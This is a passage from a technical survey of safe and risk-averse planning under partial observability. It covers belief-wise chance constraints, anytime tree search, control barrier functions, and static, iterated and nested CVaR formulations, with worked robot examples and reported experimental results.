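The experiments tested the planners on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot drives to a fixed goal past a round obstacle. In the other, it follows a target that can fly over a square obstacle that the robot has to go around. The robot can move one unit in any of eight directions or stay still, and it gets a noisy reading of its position from the nearest beacon. Each test had 50 trials of 21 planning sessions, with the robot replanning after every step. The operator φ was the probability of being safe, and ε was zero. The reward was minus the squared distance to the goal or target, with no penalty for a collision.

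CCSS-IS and FastCCSS are the same when they look only one step ahead, because the robot's current belief is already a safe belief. The table shows navigation results with 100 sampled observations per action. Each cell gives the number of trials with a collision, followed by the mean reward.

| δ | PCSS | Chance-constrained planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2, −192 | 19, −176 |
| 0.8 | 5, −187 | 25, −167 |
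| 0.7 | 7, −177 | 39, −172 |

At the same δ, PCSS had far fewer collisions and a lower reward, as one would expect from its stricter requirement.

Comparing settings that earned nearly the same reward is fairer than comparing them at equal δ, and it gives better evidence for testing each belief. PCSS at δ = 0.7 earned −177 with 7 collisions, while the chance-constrained planner at δ = 0.9 earned −176 with 19. The tracking results can't be matched this way, because the chance-constrained planner's lowest mean reward was higher than PCSS's highest.

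With a two-step planning horizon, the difference in collisions largely disappeared. At δ = 0.7, PCSS had 12 collisions in navigation, CCSS-IS had 11 and FastCCSS had 13. In tracking, they had 20, 22 and 23. This fits the earlier point that a chance constraint tightens as the horizon grows. When Zhitnikov and Indelman loosened the threshold to cancel this effect, collisions in navigation rose to 20 for CCSS-IS and 24 for FastCCSS.

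PCSS had more collisions with the longer horizon, rising from 7 to 12 in navigation and from 5 to 20 in tracking. One likely reason is that the two-step tests used only ten observations per action instead of 100. PCSS then tests fewer beliefs after each action, so it is more likely to accept an unsafe action.

In the two-step tests, planning for navigation at δ = 0.9 took about 360 seconds with PCSS, 445 with FastCCSS and 1,899 with CCSS-IS. Most of the time saved therefore comes from avoiding the importance weights and the second set of beliefs. Pruning contributes less, since PCSS expanded only 7% fewer actions than CCSS-IS.

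None of these tests used CVaR. The pruning theorem holds for any operator, so PCSS could test the CVaR of the distance to safety without changes to the search. But the experiments do not show whether a CVaR limit would make collisions shallower, or how much it would reduce the reward. Zhitnikov and Indelman's later anytime paper also defines VaR and CVaR as safety measures, but its experiments again use the probability of being safe.

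### A tree search that can stop at any time

PCSS must finish its search before it can return a reliable answer. Zhitnikov and Indelman's later planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, so the robot can interrupt it after any number of simulations. The planner keeps ε at zero and tests each new belief before adding it to the tree. If a belief fails, the planner deletes the action that led to it and everything below that action.

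The deletion alone is not enough, because earlier simulations of the action have already affected the values higher up. In Monte Carlo tree search, the value of a history $h$ is an average over all the actions tried there:

$$V(h)=\frac{\sum_a n(h,a)\,Q(h,a)}{n(h)},$$

where $n(h,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried action $a$, $Q(h,a)$ is its average reward, and $n(h)$ is the total number of tries. After deleting action $a$, the planner subtracts its contribution:

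$$n_{\text{new}}(h)=n(h)-n(h,a),\qquad V_{\text{new}}(h)=\frac{n(h)V(h)-n(h,a)Q(h,a)}{n_{\text{new}}(h)} .$$

It then corrects the value of the action that led to $h$ and continues up to the root. This takes a few subtractions and additions at each level, and the planner doesn't have to rebuild the tree.

Suppose the search has reached a belief beside the trolley ten times. It tried speeding past six times, with an average reward of 10, and creeping past four times, with an average of 5, so the belief's value is 8. It then samples a reading after speeding past, and the resulting belief fails the constraint. Deleting the speeding action reduces the original belief's visit count to four and its value to 5.

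The action that led to this belief might be "approach the trolley". Four of its simulations passed through this belief, now worth 5, and ten passed through another belief worth 4. If approaching has no immediate reward, its value falls from 6 to (4 × 5 + 10 × 4)/14 ≈ 4.3. If going to another aisle is worth 5, the robot now chooses that instead.

As a side effect, the correction reduces the weight of the belief beside the trolley from half of the average to 4/14, although the reading that leads to this belief is as likely as before. With equal weights, approaching would be worth 4.5. Further simulations can fix this imbalance, and one version of the algorithm always returns to the observation it has visited least.

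### Convergence and increasing strictness

Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that the values in this second version converge to the optimal values of the constrained problem. The probability that a given property of the search holds after $n$ visits is at least $1-Ce^{-kn^{q}}$ for some positive constants $C$, $k$ and $q$. They call this an exponential rate, but it can be slow in practice if $q$ is small. They assume that rewards are bounded and that the planner has a positive probability of sampling an action arbitrarily close to the best one. They also treat the particle filter as deterministic.

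With ε = 0, the planner deletes an action if even one belief fails, however unlikely the observation behind it, so the test becomes stricter as the search runs longer. Gaussian motion noise is unbounded, so every action will eventually produce a sample in which the robot lands inside an obstacle. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore truncate the noise, which is reasonable because real motors have limited power.

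Sensor noise causes a similar problem. An extreme reading from a Gaussian sensor can shift almost all the weight to the particle furthest in one direction. If that particle is inside an obstacle, the belief fails for any positive δ, even if the reading occurs only once in a billion drives. In the limit, choosing δ = 0.7 instead of 0.9 may therefore make little difference. A small positive ε would let the planner ignore such readings, but the anytime algorithm does not support it.

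### Results of the anytime planner

The baseline in two of the four experiments was a dual-ascent planner for continuous spaces with a budget of zero failing beliefs. The cost is never negative, so it can't fall below this budget, and the multiplier λ can only rise. The baseline's search also explores unsafe actions, whose costs count against the safe actions above them in the search tree. According to Zhitnikov and Indelman, this drives the robot away from any place where an unsafe action is possible.

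A simulated robot vacuum cleaner behaved this way when it had to reach one wall of a room while avoiding stairs and a forbidden rectangle. With 1,000 simulations per planning session, neither planner had a collision in 70 trials, but the baseline never reached the goal. Its mean reward was −46,500, compared with −28,086 for the new planner.

On a version of the LightDark problem with a cliff and a pit, both planners had only 15 simulations per planning session. The baseline collided in 16 of 70 trials and the new planner in none. But the baseline earned a higher mean reward, −76 against −115, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the new method constantly finds better actions. With 15 simulations, dual ascent has almost no time to adjust λ.

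In a third experiment, the robot had to locate itself relative to a landmark whose position was uncertain. The constraint required each belief to be at least 80% safe, yet the robot collided in 40% of runs in one layout and 36% in another. This can happen because the constraint limits the risk at each belief, not over the whole drive of up to 20 steps.

In the last experiment, which is the most informative about sampling, a robot had to push a puck into a goal without either touching the obstacles. Zhitnikov and Indelman varied δ and switched off the test on the predicted belief, which is the belief before the next observation. The table shows the results for the version that carries unsafe particles forward, with 20 runs per row.

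| δ | Predicted belief tested | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 30% | 85% |
| 0.7 | Yes | 70% | 80% |
| 0.7 | No | 30% | 90% |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | No | 20% | 90% |

In the last row, the planner required every sampled posterior belief to be completely safe, but 80% of the runs still had a collision because the tree contained too few observations to reveal the danger. When the planner also tested the predicted belief, the robot never collided, but it never reached the goal either. At δ = 0.7, the same test raised the share of safe runs from 30% to 70%, with a smaller drop in completed tasks. These percentages are rough because each row has 20 runs, but the predicted test has a large effect.

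### Information gain in large maps

Early stopping is especially useful when evaluating each belief takes a lot of computation. Zhitnikov and Indelman applied it in 2023 to active SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), in which a robot chooses where to drive while it builds a map and works out its own position. The hidden state includes the robot's whole path and the position of every landmark it has seen, so it grows as the robot explores. Calculating information gain then requires finding the entropy of a very high-dimensional distribution.

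The robot chooses between fixed paths. Because it can see only nearby landmarks, the size of an observation depends on where the robot is. The planner therefore samples which landmarks will be visible before it samples the readings. It then applies the cumulative test to each sampled sequence.

Many planners for this problem consider only the most likely observation at each step. This is much faster, but it can't show how often the gain will be too small. In the earlier example of the single range reading, the most likely reading is "free". A planner that considered only that reading would calculate that the robot is certain to meet a requirement of 0.3 bits, although it would fall short 36% of the time.

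The designer may not know what gain to require, so Zhitnikov and Indelman also let the planner choose the path that maximizes the gain achieved with probability at least 1 − ε. This is a VaR objective on the gain, and early stopping helps here too. If the best path so far achieves 2 bits by this measure, with $m=100$ and ε = 0.1, the planner can drop another path as soon as 11 of its sampled sequences have gained 2 bits or less.

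The planner can further reduce computation by using lower and upper bounds on the information gain that are quick to compute. If the lower bound exceeds δ, the sequence passes, and the planner doesn't need the exact value. If the bounds lie on either side of δ, it has to tighten them. Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that these shortcuts return a solution of the same quality as the full calculation, and they report large speedups in realistic simulations. As with PCSS, the proof compares two calculations on the same samples, so it does not cover sampling error.

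### Shields and belief barrier functions

A designer who already has a good planner may prefer to add a *shield*, a filter that blocks any action that violates a chosen safety definition. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023) apply one outside the tree search of a POMCP planner. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the search then plans with actions the robot will not be able to take.

In the earlier choice between the trolley and another aisle, driving past the trolley is worth 10, waiting is worth 4, and the other aisle is worth 9. If the plan is to drive past regardless of the reading, the robot will approach the trolley. If a shield then makes it wait after a "blocked" reading, which happens half the time, the average reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The shield prevents the dangerous action, but a planner that accounted for the shield would have chosen the other aisle.

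A *control barrier function* makes a smaller correction. It was developed for robots that move continuously and know their state $x$. The designer defines a safety margin $q(x)$, which is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge, and a function $B(x)$ that grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. The robot's motion must have the form

$$dx=\big(f(x)+G(x)u\big)\,dt+\sigma(x)\,dW,$$

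where $u$ is the control input, such as a speed or a force, and $W$ is random noise. This form is called *control-affine*, because the input enters linearly. The filter then requires

$$\frac{\partial B}{\partial x}\big(f(x)+G(x)u\big)+\frac12\,\mathrm{tr}\Big[\sigma^{\top}\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial x^2}\,\sigma\Big]\ \le\ k\big(q(x)\big),$$

where $k$ is an increasing function with $k(0)=0$. The left side is the expected rate at which $B$ grows. The condition lets $B$ grow while the robot is far from the edge, but allows less and less growth as the robot gets closer. If the robot starts in the safe region and satisfies the condition at all times, it stays there with probability 1. Since the condition is linear in $u$, the filter can find the permitted input closest to the planner's choice by solving a small quadratic programme.

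*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) applies this idea to beliefs, building on the same group's earlier filters for Gaussian and particle beliefs. Those filters limited the risk at each moment, as a belief-wise constraint does, while the new version limits the probability of failure over a finite horizon.

It does this with conformal prediction, which turns a set of past scores into a bound on a new one. Given $k$ scores in increasing order, the bound is the score at position $\lceil (k+1)(1-\eta)\rceil$, and the new score exceeds it with probability at most η. With 99 scores and η = 0.05, the bound is the 95th score. A finite bound at this η requires at least 19 scores. The guarantee requires the new score to come from the same distribution as the old ones, independently of them, so it may fail if the robot moves to a different kind of environment.

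A filter can also leave a robot stuck, because a robot that is very uncertain about its position may be unable to reach the goal with acceptable risk. Vahs and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to train a separate controller that gathers information. They argue that a single tree search handles both tasks poorly because safety needs fast reactions while information gathering needs a long horizon. Short time steps keep the search from looking far ahead, and long ones make the robot slow to react.

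They tested the system in simulation and on a space-robotics platform where the robot located itself by detecting impacts with the walls. The filter worked in real time on beliefs with more than 10,000 dimensions. They report better safety and task success than with leading constrained POMDP solvers.

The main restriction is that the model must be control-affine. A wheeled robot that controls its speed and turning rate fits this model, but one that chooses between a few fixed manoeuvres does not. Zhitnikov and Indelman raise this objection to earlier barrier methods, noting that it is unclear how to enforce a constraint through the derivative of a barrier function without control-affine dynamics. Their tree search needs only a simulator of the motion and a way to calculate the probability of each observation, but it takes far longer to choose an action than a filter that solves one quadratic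 programme.

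## Applying CVaR to cumulative cost or to future beliefs

A belief-wise constraint applies to one belief at a time. Other planners take the current belief as given and apply CVaR to future outcomes, treating risk as the chance that later observations and costs turn out badly.

*Static CVaR* applies the measure once, to the distribution of the total cost:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C),\qquad C=\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(b_t,a_t).$$

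The total cost $C$ is random because future observations determine the robot's future beliefs. A designer can also maximise expected reward subject to a static CVaR constraint, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le\kappa$. By the earlier argument, the probability that the total cost exceeds $\kappa$ is then at most $\alpha$.

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, give share trading as an example that suits this objective. A trader cares about losses over the whole period, and it would be odd to call particular share prices unsafe. For a robot that must monitor fuel and obstacles, a single total cost can also cover both.

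### A plan the robot later wants to abandon

Suppose the robot takes a reading that is equally likely to be "free" or "blocked". After "free", the rest of the drive costs 10. After "blocked", the robot can turn back, which costs 50, or nudge the trolley. The nudge is equally likely to open a short cut, which costs 0, or jam the trolley, which costs 80. Let α be 0.5.

| Plan after "blocked" | Possible total costs | CVaR before the reading | CVaR after "blocked" |
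|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back | 10 (50%), 50 (50%) | 50 | 50 |
| Nudge | 10 (50%), 0 (25%), 80 (25%) | 45 | 80 |

Before the reading, the worst half of the nudging plan's outcomes consists of the 25% of cases that cost 80 and another 25% that cost 10, so its CVaR is 45 and it is the better plan. After the robot reads "blocked", the worst half of the remaining outcomes consists only of the jam, so the CVaR of nudging rises to 80 and turning back is now the better plan.

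A risk measure is *time-consistent* if this cannot happen. Ahmadi and colleagues define this to mean that if two cost sequences are identical up to some future time, and the first is at least as good from then on, the first is also at least as good now. The two plans here are identical until the reading and after a reading of "free", and turning back is better after "blocked". A time-consistent measure would therefore have to rank turning back higher from the start, and static CVaR does not.

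The ordinary Bellman recursion fails for the same reason. It chooses the best action at each later belief first, then works back to the root. With α = 0.5 at every belief, it would choose to turn back, so it would never find the plan that scores 45. The right action after "blocked" depends on what would have happened after "free", and the "blocked" belief does not contain that information.

An online planner that starts afresh after each reading has the same problem. It would approach the trolley planning to nudge it, then turn back, and its overall CVaR would be 50. If the designer set a limit of κ = 47, the robot's actual behavior would violate it even though the original plan satisfied it.

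### A budget variable restores the recursion

Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula offers a way out. It gives

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{w}\Big\{w+\frac1\alpha\,\min_\pi\mathbb{E}\big[(C-w)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed threshold $w$, the inner problem minimises an expectation, namely the average amount by which the total cost exceeds $w$. The robot can solve it step by step if it keeps track of how much of $w$ it has left. Without discounting, the recursion is

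$$U_n(b,w)=\min_a\sum_z P(z\mid b,a)\;U_{n-1}\big(b^{a,z},\,w-c(b,a)\big),\qquad U_0(b,w)=\max(-w,0).$$

The state now consists of the belief and the remaining budget. If the budget becomes negative, every further unit of cost counts in full.

In the example, the best threshold is 10. The reading costs nothing, so the robot still has a budget of 10 after "blocked". Turning back would exceed it by 40. Nudging would exceed it by 70 half the time, or 35 on average, so the robot nudges the trolley as planned. The robot needs to track the remaining budget to make this choice, because its belief alone doesn't contain enough information.

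The same method works for a constraint. Static CVaR is at most κ if and only if some threshold $w$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-w)^+\big]\le\alpha(\kappa-w).$$

For each $w$, this is an ordinary expected-cost constraint with a larger state, so the tools for constrained POMDPs apply. As in other constrained POMDPs, a plan can satisfy the constraint at the root but violate it after an observation. For example, with κ = 47, the nudging plan is feasible at the root, but its CVaR is 80 after "blocked".

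Bäuerle and Ott used a state of this kind for fully observed problems in 2011. Chow and Ghavamzadeh added CVaR constraints to such problems in 2014, using gradient methods. In *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues point out that these methods find only locally optimal policies, whose values may be above or below the true optimum, and assume that at least one policy satisfies the constraint.

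The main drawback is that adding the budget makes the state space infinite, even if the original problem has only a few states. The budget is a continuous variable with no natural limits, and in a POMDP it adds another dimension to a belief space that is already infinite.

### Why tracking the risk level can fail

Chow and three co-authors proposed a more compact variable in 2015. They keep track of the tail fraction itself, which always lies between 0 and 1. Their starting point is a correct formula for the CVaR of a fixed plan:

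$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_{\xi}\sum_z P(z)\,\xi_z\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi_z}(C\mid z),\qquad 0\le\xi_z\le\frac1\alpha,\quad \sum_z P(z)\,\xi_z=1.$$

The overall tail consists of the worst part of each branch, and $\alpha\xi_z$ is the fraction of branch $z$ in the tail. For the nudging plan, the tail contains the worst half of each branch, so both values of ξ are 1 and the formula gives 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45.

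To find the best plan, Chow and his co-authors let the robot choose its best action for every possible tail fraction, and then maximised over ξ. Many researchers built on this method for several years. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can miss the optimal policy, however finely the planner divides the tail fractions.

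The method takes the two steps in the wrong order. It lets the action adapt to each possible tail, but a real plan has to fix its action first, and the tail then consists of that plan's worst outcomes.

In the robot example, let $y$ be the fraction of the "blocked" branch that falls in the tail. Turning back has a cost of 50 for any $y$. Nudging has a cost of 80 when $y$ is at most 0.5 and $40/y$ above that, so the two actions tie at $y=0.8$. The maximum over ξ occurs at this point and equals 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42. The lowest CVaR of any plan is 45, so no plan achieves 42. Because the actions tie at this point, the method may return the plan that turns back, which has a CVaR of 50.

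The result contradicts two theorems in the 2015 paper and the optimality claims of several later algorithms. Hau and colleagues note that it also affects applications in automated driving. The formula is still correct for evaluating a fixed plan, and methods that use the budget variable are unaffected. Hau and colleagues also give a correct risk-level method for VaR, which avoids exchanging the minimum and maximum.

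Godbout and Durand (2025) traced the failure to how the recursion evaluates a policy in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. When a policy's actions depend on the current risk level, the recursion may calculate a value that differs from the policy's true CVaR. The error is always optimistic, as with the 42 above.

Godbout and Durand also asked whether a better algorithm could repair the method, and found that it largely could not. Tracking risk levels was attractive partly because a single calculation seemed to give the best policy for every starting α. They construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting α, because different starting levels require different actions at the same state and risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each α that the designer cares about, as budget methods already do. Their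 analysis covers deterministic policies in finite, fully observed problems. A belief MDP is a larger problem of the same kind, so there is little reason to expect the method to do better in a POMDP.

### Iterated CVaR

*Iterated CVaR* avoids the conflict between present and future rankings by applying the measure at every step:

$$V_n(b)=\min_a\Big\{c(b,a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V_{n-1}(b^{a,z})\big]\Big\},\qquad z\sim P(z\mid b,a).$$

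This is the usual recursion with CVaR in place of the average over observations. Ahmadi and colleagues proved in 2019 that a recursion of this form gives optimal policies for POMDPs under a broad class of coherent risk measures. In the example, the "blocked" belief has a value of 50 and the "free" belief 10. The worse half of the outcomes is "blocked", so the value at the root is 50. The robot plans to turn back after observing "blocked", and turning back is still its preferred action once it has made that observation.

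Iterated CVaR is harder to interpret than static CVaR. Static CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average cost of the worst tenth of drives. Iterated CVaR takes the worst tenth of the worst tenth, and so on at each step. Suppose a collision costing 100 happens only after three bad readings in a row, each with probability 0.1. The collision has probability 0.001, so static CVaR is 0.001 × 100 / 0.1 = 1. Iterated CVaR is 100, the same as if the collision were certain. Iterated CVaR can also change if the designer divides the same drive into more steps.

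However, iterated CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. Suppose one of two equally likely readings leads to a guaranteed cost of 19, and the other to a cost of 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the second branch has a value of 20, and so does the root, because the recursion uses only the worse branch. Static CVaR averages the cases that cost 100 with most of those that cost 19, which gives (0.05 × 100 + 0.45 × 19)/0.5 = 27.1. Meeting a limit on iterated CVaR therefore doesn't guarantee meeting the same limit on static CVaR.

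### Nested constraints and finite-state controllers

Ahmadi and colleagues extended this approach to constraints in their 2021 paper. With CVaR as the measure, a nested constraint has the form

$$c_0+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big(\gamma c_1+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\gamma^2c_2+\dots\big)\Big)\le\kappa,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and each CVaR uses what the agent will know at that step. The objective is nested in the same way, with costs of its own.

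Even with a time-consistent risk measure, a plan that satisfies the constraint at the root can violate it at a later belief. Suppose one reading, with probability 0.2, leads to a belief where the nested CVaR is 60, and the only other reading leads to one where it is 10. At α = 0.5, the value at the root is (0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = 30. The plan therefore satisfies a limit of 30 at the root, but with probability 0.2 it reaches a belief where the nested CVaR is twice that limit.

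To solve the constrained problem, Ahmadi and colleagues weight the constrained cost by a Lagrange multiplier λ, as in the expected-cost case, and write one recursion for the combined cost. This is exact for expectations but gives only a lower bound on the optimal value for CVaR, for two reasons. The CVaR of a sum can be less than the sum of the CVaRs, and exchanging the order of minimising over policies and maximising over λ can lower the value further. The resulting optimisation problem is also not convex, so their solver finds local solutions.

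Because there are infinitely many beliefs, both papers replace the belief with a *finite-state controller*, a small memory with finitely many internal states. After each observation, the controller randomly chooses an action and its next internal state, with probabilities that the algorithm adjusts. The algorithm calculates the current controller's risk, improves one internal state at a time, and adds new states when it finds no further improvement. In the 2021 version, when the risk measure is CVaR, the algorithm finds each improvement by solving a linear programme.

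This replacement changes the risk that the planner measures. The controller's recursion runs over pairs of a hidden state and an internal state, and applies CVaR to the next pair. It therefore calculates risk one step ahead as if the hidden state were visible, and averages over the initial belief only at the start. The recursion over beliefs applies CVaR to the agent's next belief, so the two recursions can rank policies differently.

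The papers also differ on how limiting memory affects cost. The 2019 paper states that the best controller has at least as high a cost as the best belief-based policy, as expected when searching a smaller set of policies. The 2021 paper states the reverse inequality. The CVaR values it reports are lower bounds, so they can't confirm that a controller satisfies its constraint, and the failure rates are more informative.

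In the 2019 experiment, a robot crossed a 10 × 10 grid with 15 obstacles. It had two internal memory states and a sensor that detected only whether the next cell contained an obstacle. In 100 test runs with randomly shifted obstacles and targets, a nearly risk-neutral controller with α = 0.9 failed 43 times. With α = 0.1, the controller took longer routes and failed three times.

The 2021 experiments added a fuel budget and allowed up to six internal states. They also tested Entropic Value at Risk (EVaR), a coherent measure that is never lower than CVaR at the same α. The table gives the share of runs, out of 100, that had a collision.

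| Risk measure | 10 × 10 grid | 20 × 20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 15% | 37% |
| CVaR, α = 0.7 | 9% | 22% |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 4% | 16% |
| EVaR, α = 0.7 | 5% | 11% |
| EVaR, α = 0.2 | 2% | 6% |

The trend is clear, but the paper's text and its table of results differ on the details. The text gives α as 0.15, with 8 and 16 uncertain obstacles, while the table lists the values of α above, with 3 and 9 obstacles. CVaR was also slower to compute, taking 7.6 seconds per iteration on the larger grid at α = 0.2, compared with 0.3 seconds for the expectation.

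The tests moved some obstacles after planning, so these rates partly measure how well a policy performs with a wrong map. CVaR should help because it equals the highest expected cost under any distribution that multiplies each outcome's probability by at most 1/α. A policy with low CVaR is therefore protected against limited errors in the model.

### Planning online with iterated CVaR

A finite-state controller has to be calculated in advance for a problem with a finite number of states. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) instead builds a belief tree from the robot's current belief. The simplest of its three planners uses sparse sampling, as PCSS does. It simulates $N$ next beliefs for each action and values them recursively, but combines the values with CVaR instead of averaging them. The other two planners modify POMCPOW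 and PFT-DPW, two Monte Carlo tree searches for continuous spaces. An ordinary search updates a running average after each simulation. The modified searches recalculate CVaR from all the next beliefs stored under an action, because a new sample can change which outcomes belong to the tail. They also drop the quick random simulations that ordinary searches use to estimate the value of a new belief.

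A search that uses iterated CVaR also needs a different exploration rule. The usual bonus for rarely tried actions comes from an error bound for averages. Pariente and Indelman derive their bonus from an error bound for iterated CVaR, which makes it proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. With a smaller α, fewer samples fall in the tail, so the search tries each action more often.

The modified POMCPOW's pseudocode counts each stored observation once when it calculates CVaR. This is reasonable for a continuous sensor, where almost every reading is new. But if a sensor has only a few possible readings, a rare one would count as much as a common one, which could distort the estimates.

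For a fixed policy with $n$ steps left, their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − η, the true value exceeds the estimate by no more than

$$\gamma\,\Delta R\left(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{n-k}{\alpha^k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{5}{\alpha N}\ln\frac{3(N^n-1)}{\eta(N-1)}},$$

where $\Delta R$ is the range of the one-step cost. The bound in the other direction is similar, with a factor of $1/\alpha$ in place of $1/\sqrt\alpha$. When the planner also chooses the actions, their number enters the logarithm. The error shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, but the largest term in the sum is $1/\alpha^{n-1}$, so the bound deteriorates quickly with a small α and a long horizon. It applies to the particle version of the problem, not the original POMDP.

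The powers of $1/\alpha$ in the sum come from one step in the proof, and a tighter argument would remove them. If every value one step ahead is too low by at most $e$, the proof bounds the resulting underestimate of CVaR by $e/\alpha$. The monotonicity and translation properties of coherent measures reduce this bound to $e$, because they imply that raising every cost by at most $e$ raises CVaR by at most $e$. The sum then becomes $n(n+1)/2$, and the only remaining power of $\alpha$ is inside the square root. The published bound therefore overstates how hard iterated CVaR is to estimate.

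Pariente and Indelman tested the two tree searches at α = 0.1 on LightDark and on Laser Tag, in which a robot chases an opponent using noisy range readings. Each planner ran for 200 episodes with four seconds per step. The table gives the estimated iterated CVaR of the cost.

| Planner | Laser Tag | LightDark |
|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 15.06 | 25.73 |
| POMCPOW with iterated CVaR | 12.47 | 16.72 |
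| PFT-DPW | 26.04 | 37.68 |
| PFT-DPW with iterated CVaR | 16.33 | 18.52 |

The reductions range from 17% to 51%, and the differences are well outside the confidence intervals. The scores are rough because they come from only five next beliefs per step over three steps. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of five samples is the largest of them. The comparison also uses only the measure that the new planners minimise, so it does not show how much higher their average cost was or whether the robot had fewer serious accidents.

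### Bounding static CVaR with a cheaper model

Estimating static CVaR takes many simulated drives, since only a fraction α of them fall in the tail, and each drive is slow to simulate if the sensor model is complicated. Pariente and Indelman (2024), in *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees*, proposed simulating with a simpler, faster model and calculating how far the resulting CVaR could be from the true one. That paper was purely theoretical. Their 2026 paper on accelerated evaluation extends the theory and adds experiments.

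Let $X$ be the total cost under the true model and $Y$ the total cost under the cheaper one. Suppose their distribution functions differ by at most $g$ at every point (the papers call this gap ε). If $g<\alpha$ and $\alpha+g\le1$, then

$$\Big(1+\frac g\alpha\Big)\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha+g}(Y)-\frac g\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_g(Y)\ \le\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac g\alpha\Big)\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha-g}(Y)+\frac g\alpha\,x_{\max},$$

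where $x_{\max}$ is the largest possible total cost under either model. The 2024 version of the general inequality used the largest cost under the cheaper model alone, which is not enough if the true model allows a larger one.

The upper bound covers the case where the true model gives an extra probability $g$ to the worst possible cost. The lower bound covers the case where the worst fraction $g$ of the simulated outcomes does not occur in the true model, so the formula drops those outcomes and averages over the next worst fraction α.

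Suppose the ten costs used earlier (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 10, 30 and 50) are the totals from ten equally likely drives under the model that takes less computation, and the largest possible total is 100. With α = 0.2 and $g=0.1$, the lower bound leaves out 50 and is the average of the next two totals, 30 and 10, which is 20. The upper bound is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75. If $g$ is α or more, the upper bound is the largest possible total.

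When the cheaper model simplifies only the sensor, the planner can calculate the gap by adding up the differences between the two sensor models along the simulated drives:

$$g=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\Big[\int\big|O(z\mid s_{t+1})-O_{\text{cheap}}(z\mid s_{t+1})\big|\,dz\Big].$$

It computes the integrals in advance for a set of sample states, then reweights them during planning for the states the robot may visit, so it never has to use the computationally demanding model online. The gap tends to grow with the horizon, but not while the robot is somewhere with no observations. The formula is also looser than necessary. The probabilities that two distributions assign to an event can differ by at most half of this integral, so the same argument should work with half the gap.

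A planner can use these bounds to discard any action whose lower bound is above another action's upper bound. In the experiments, the true sensor model was a mixture of several Gaussian distributions and the simpler one was a single Gaussian. For fixed action sequences, calculating the bounds with the simpler model was about 21 times faster than with the true model on LightDark, 9 times on Laser Tag and 8 times on a task where the robot pushes an object. For a policy from BetaZero's neural network on LightDark, it was about 5 times faster. The method saves time only if simulating the motion takes less time than using the true sensor model.

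The bounds ranked a dangerous path below a safe one in all three environments. These comparisons were easy because Pariente and Indelman chose one path that crossed a hazard and one that avoided it. A planner usually has to choose between actions that are much more alike.

The guarantee can also be weak. To get narrower bounds, a planner can replace the largest possible total cost with the largest one it has sampled, and likewise for the smallest. With $N$ sampled drives, each bound then holds with a guaranteed probability of only

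$$(1-\eta)\Big(\frac{N}{N+1}-g\Big).$$

In Laser Tag, the estimated gap was about 0.52, larger than the α of 0.5, so the guaranteed probability would be less than one half. The theorem therefore gives little support for the ranking, which may still be correct.

### What averaging over the belief leaves out

Most of these POMDP methods average the cost of each belief over its states before they apply CVaR. Like an expected-cost constraint, they therefore treat the ten-particle belief the same as one in which every particle costs 10. A smaller α makes no difference, because the averaging has already removed the severe outcomes.

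The example of the broken and perfect sensors from the first section shows this most clearly. If the robot drives on regardless, its expected cost is 26 with either sensor. With the broken sensor, every simulated future has a cost of 26, so static and iterated CVaR are both 26 for any α. With the perfect sensor, 26% of the futures have a cost of 100, so both measures are 100 at α = 0.2. These planners therefore give the same physical danger a lower score when the robot is less able to detect it.

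Neither measure requires averaging the cost over the states in a belief. The 2026 bounds for the model that needs less computation also hold when the cost is another function of the whole belief, so a designer could choose a function that still accounts for severe outcomes. Static CVaR can also apply to the costs of the actual states instead of the beliefs. The robot would then not know how much of its budget it had used, so it would need a joint belief over the state and the remaining budget.

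## Applying CVaR to the immediate cost within the current belief

Pariente and Indelman apply CVaR at the point where the planners in the last section take an average. They replace the expected immediate cost of an action with the CVaR of that cost over the states in the current belief, the *CVaR cost*:

$$c_\alpha(b,a)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[c(s,a)\big],\qquad s\sim b.$$

The rest of the recursion is the ordinary one, with an average over future observations:

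$$V_n(b)=\min_a\Big[c_\alpha(b,a)+\gamma\sum_z P(z\mid b,a)\,V_{n-1}(b^{a,z})\Big].$$

Suppose the ten particles used earlier give the cost of driving past the trolley at normal speed, and creeping past has a cost of 15 in every state. Driving at normal speed has a lower average cost, 10, but its CVaR cost at α = 0.2 is 40, so the robot creeps. The method reduces to ordinary planning when α = 1. It also does so when the robot knows the state, because each action then has only one possible cost.

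### Reusing ordinary planners

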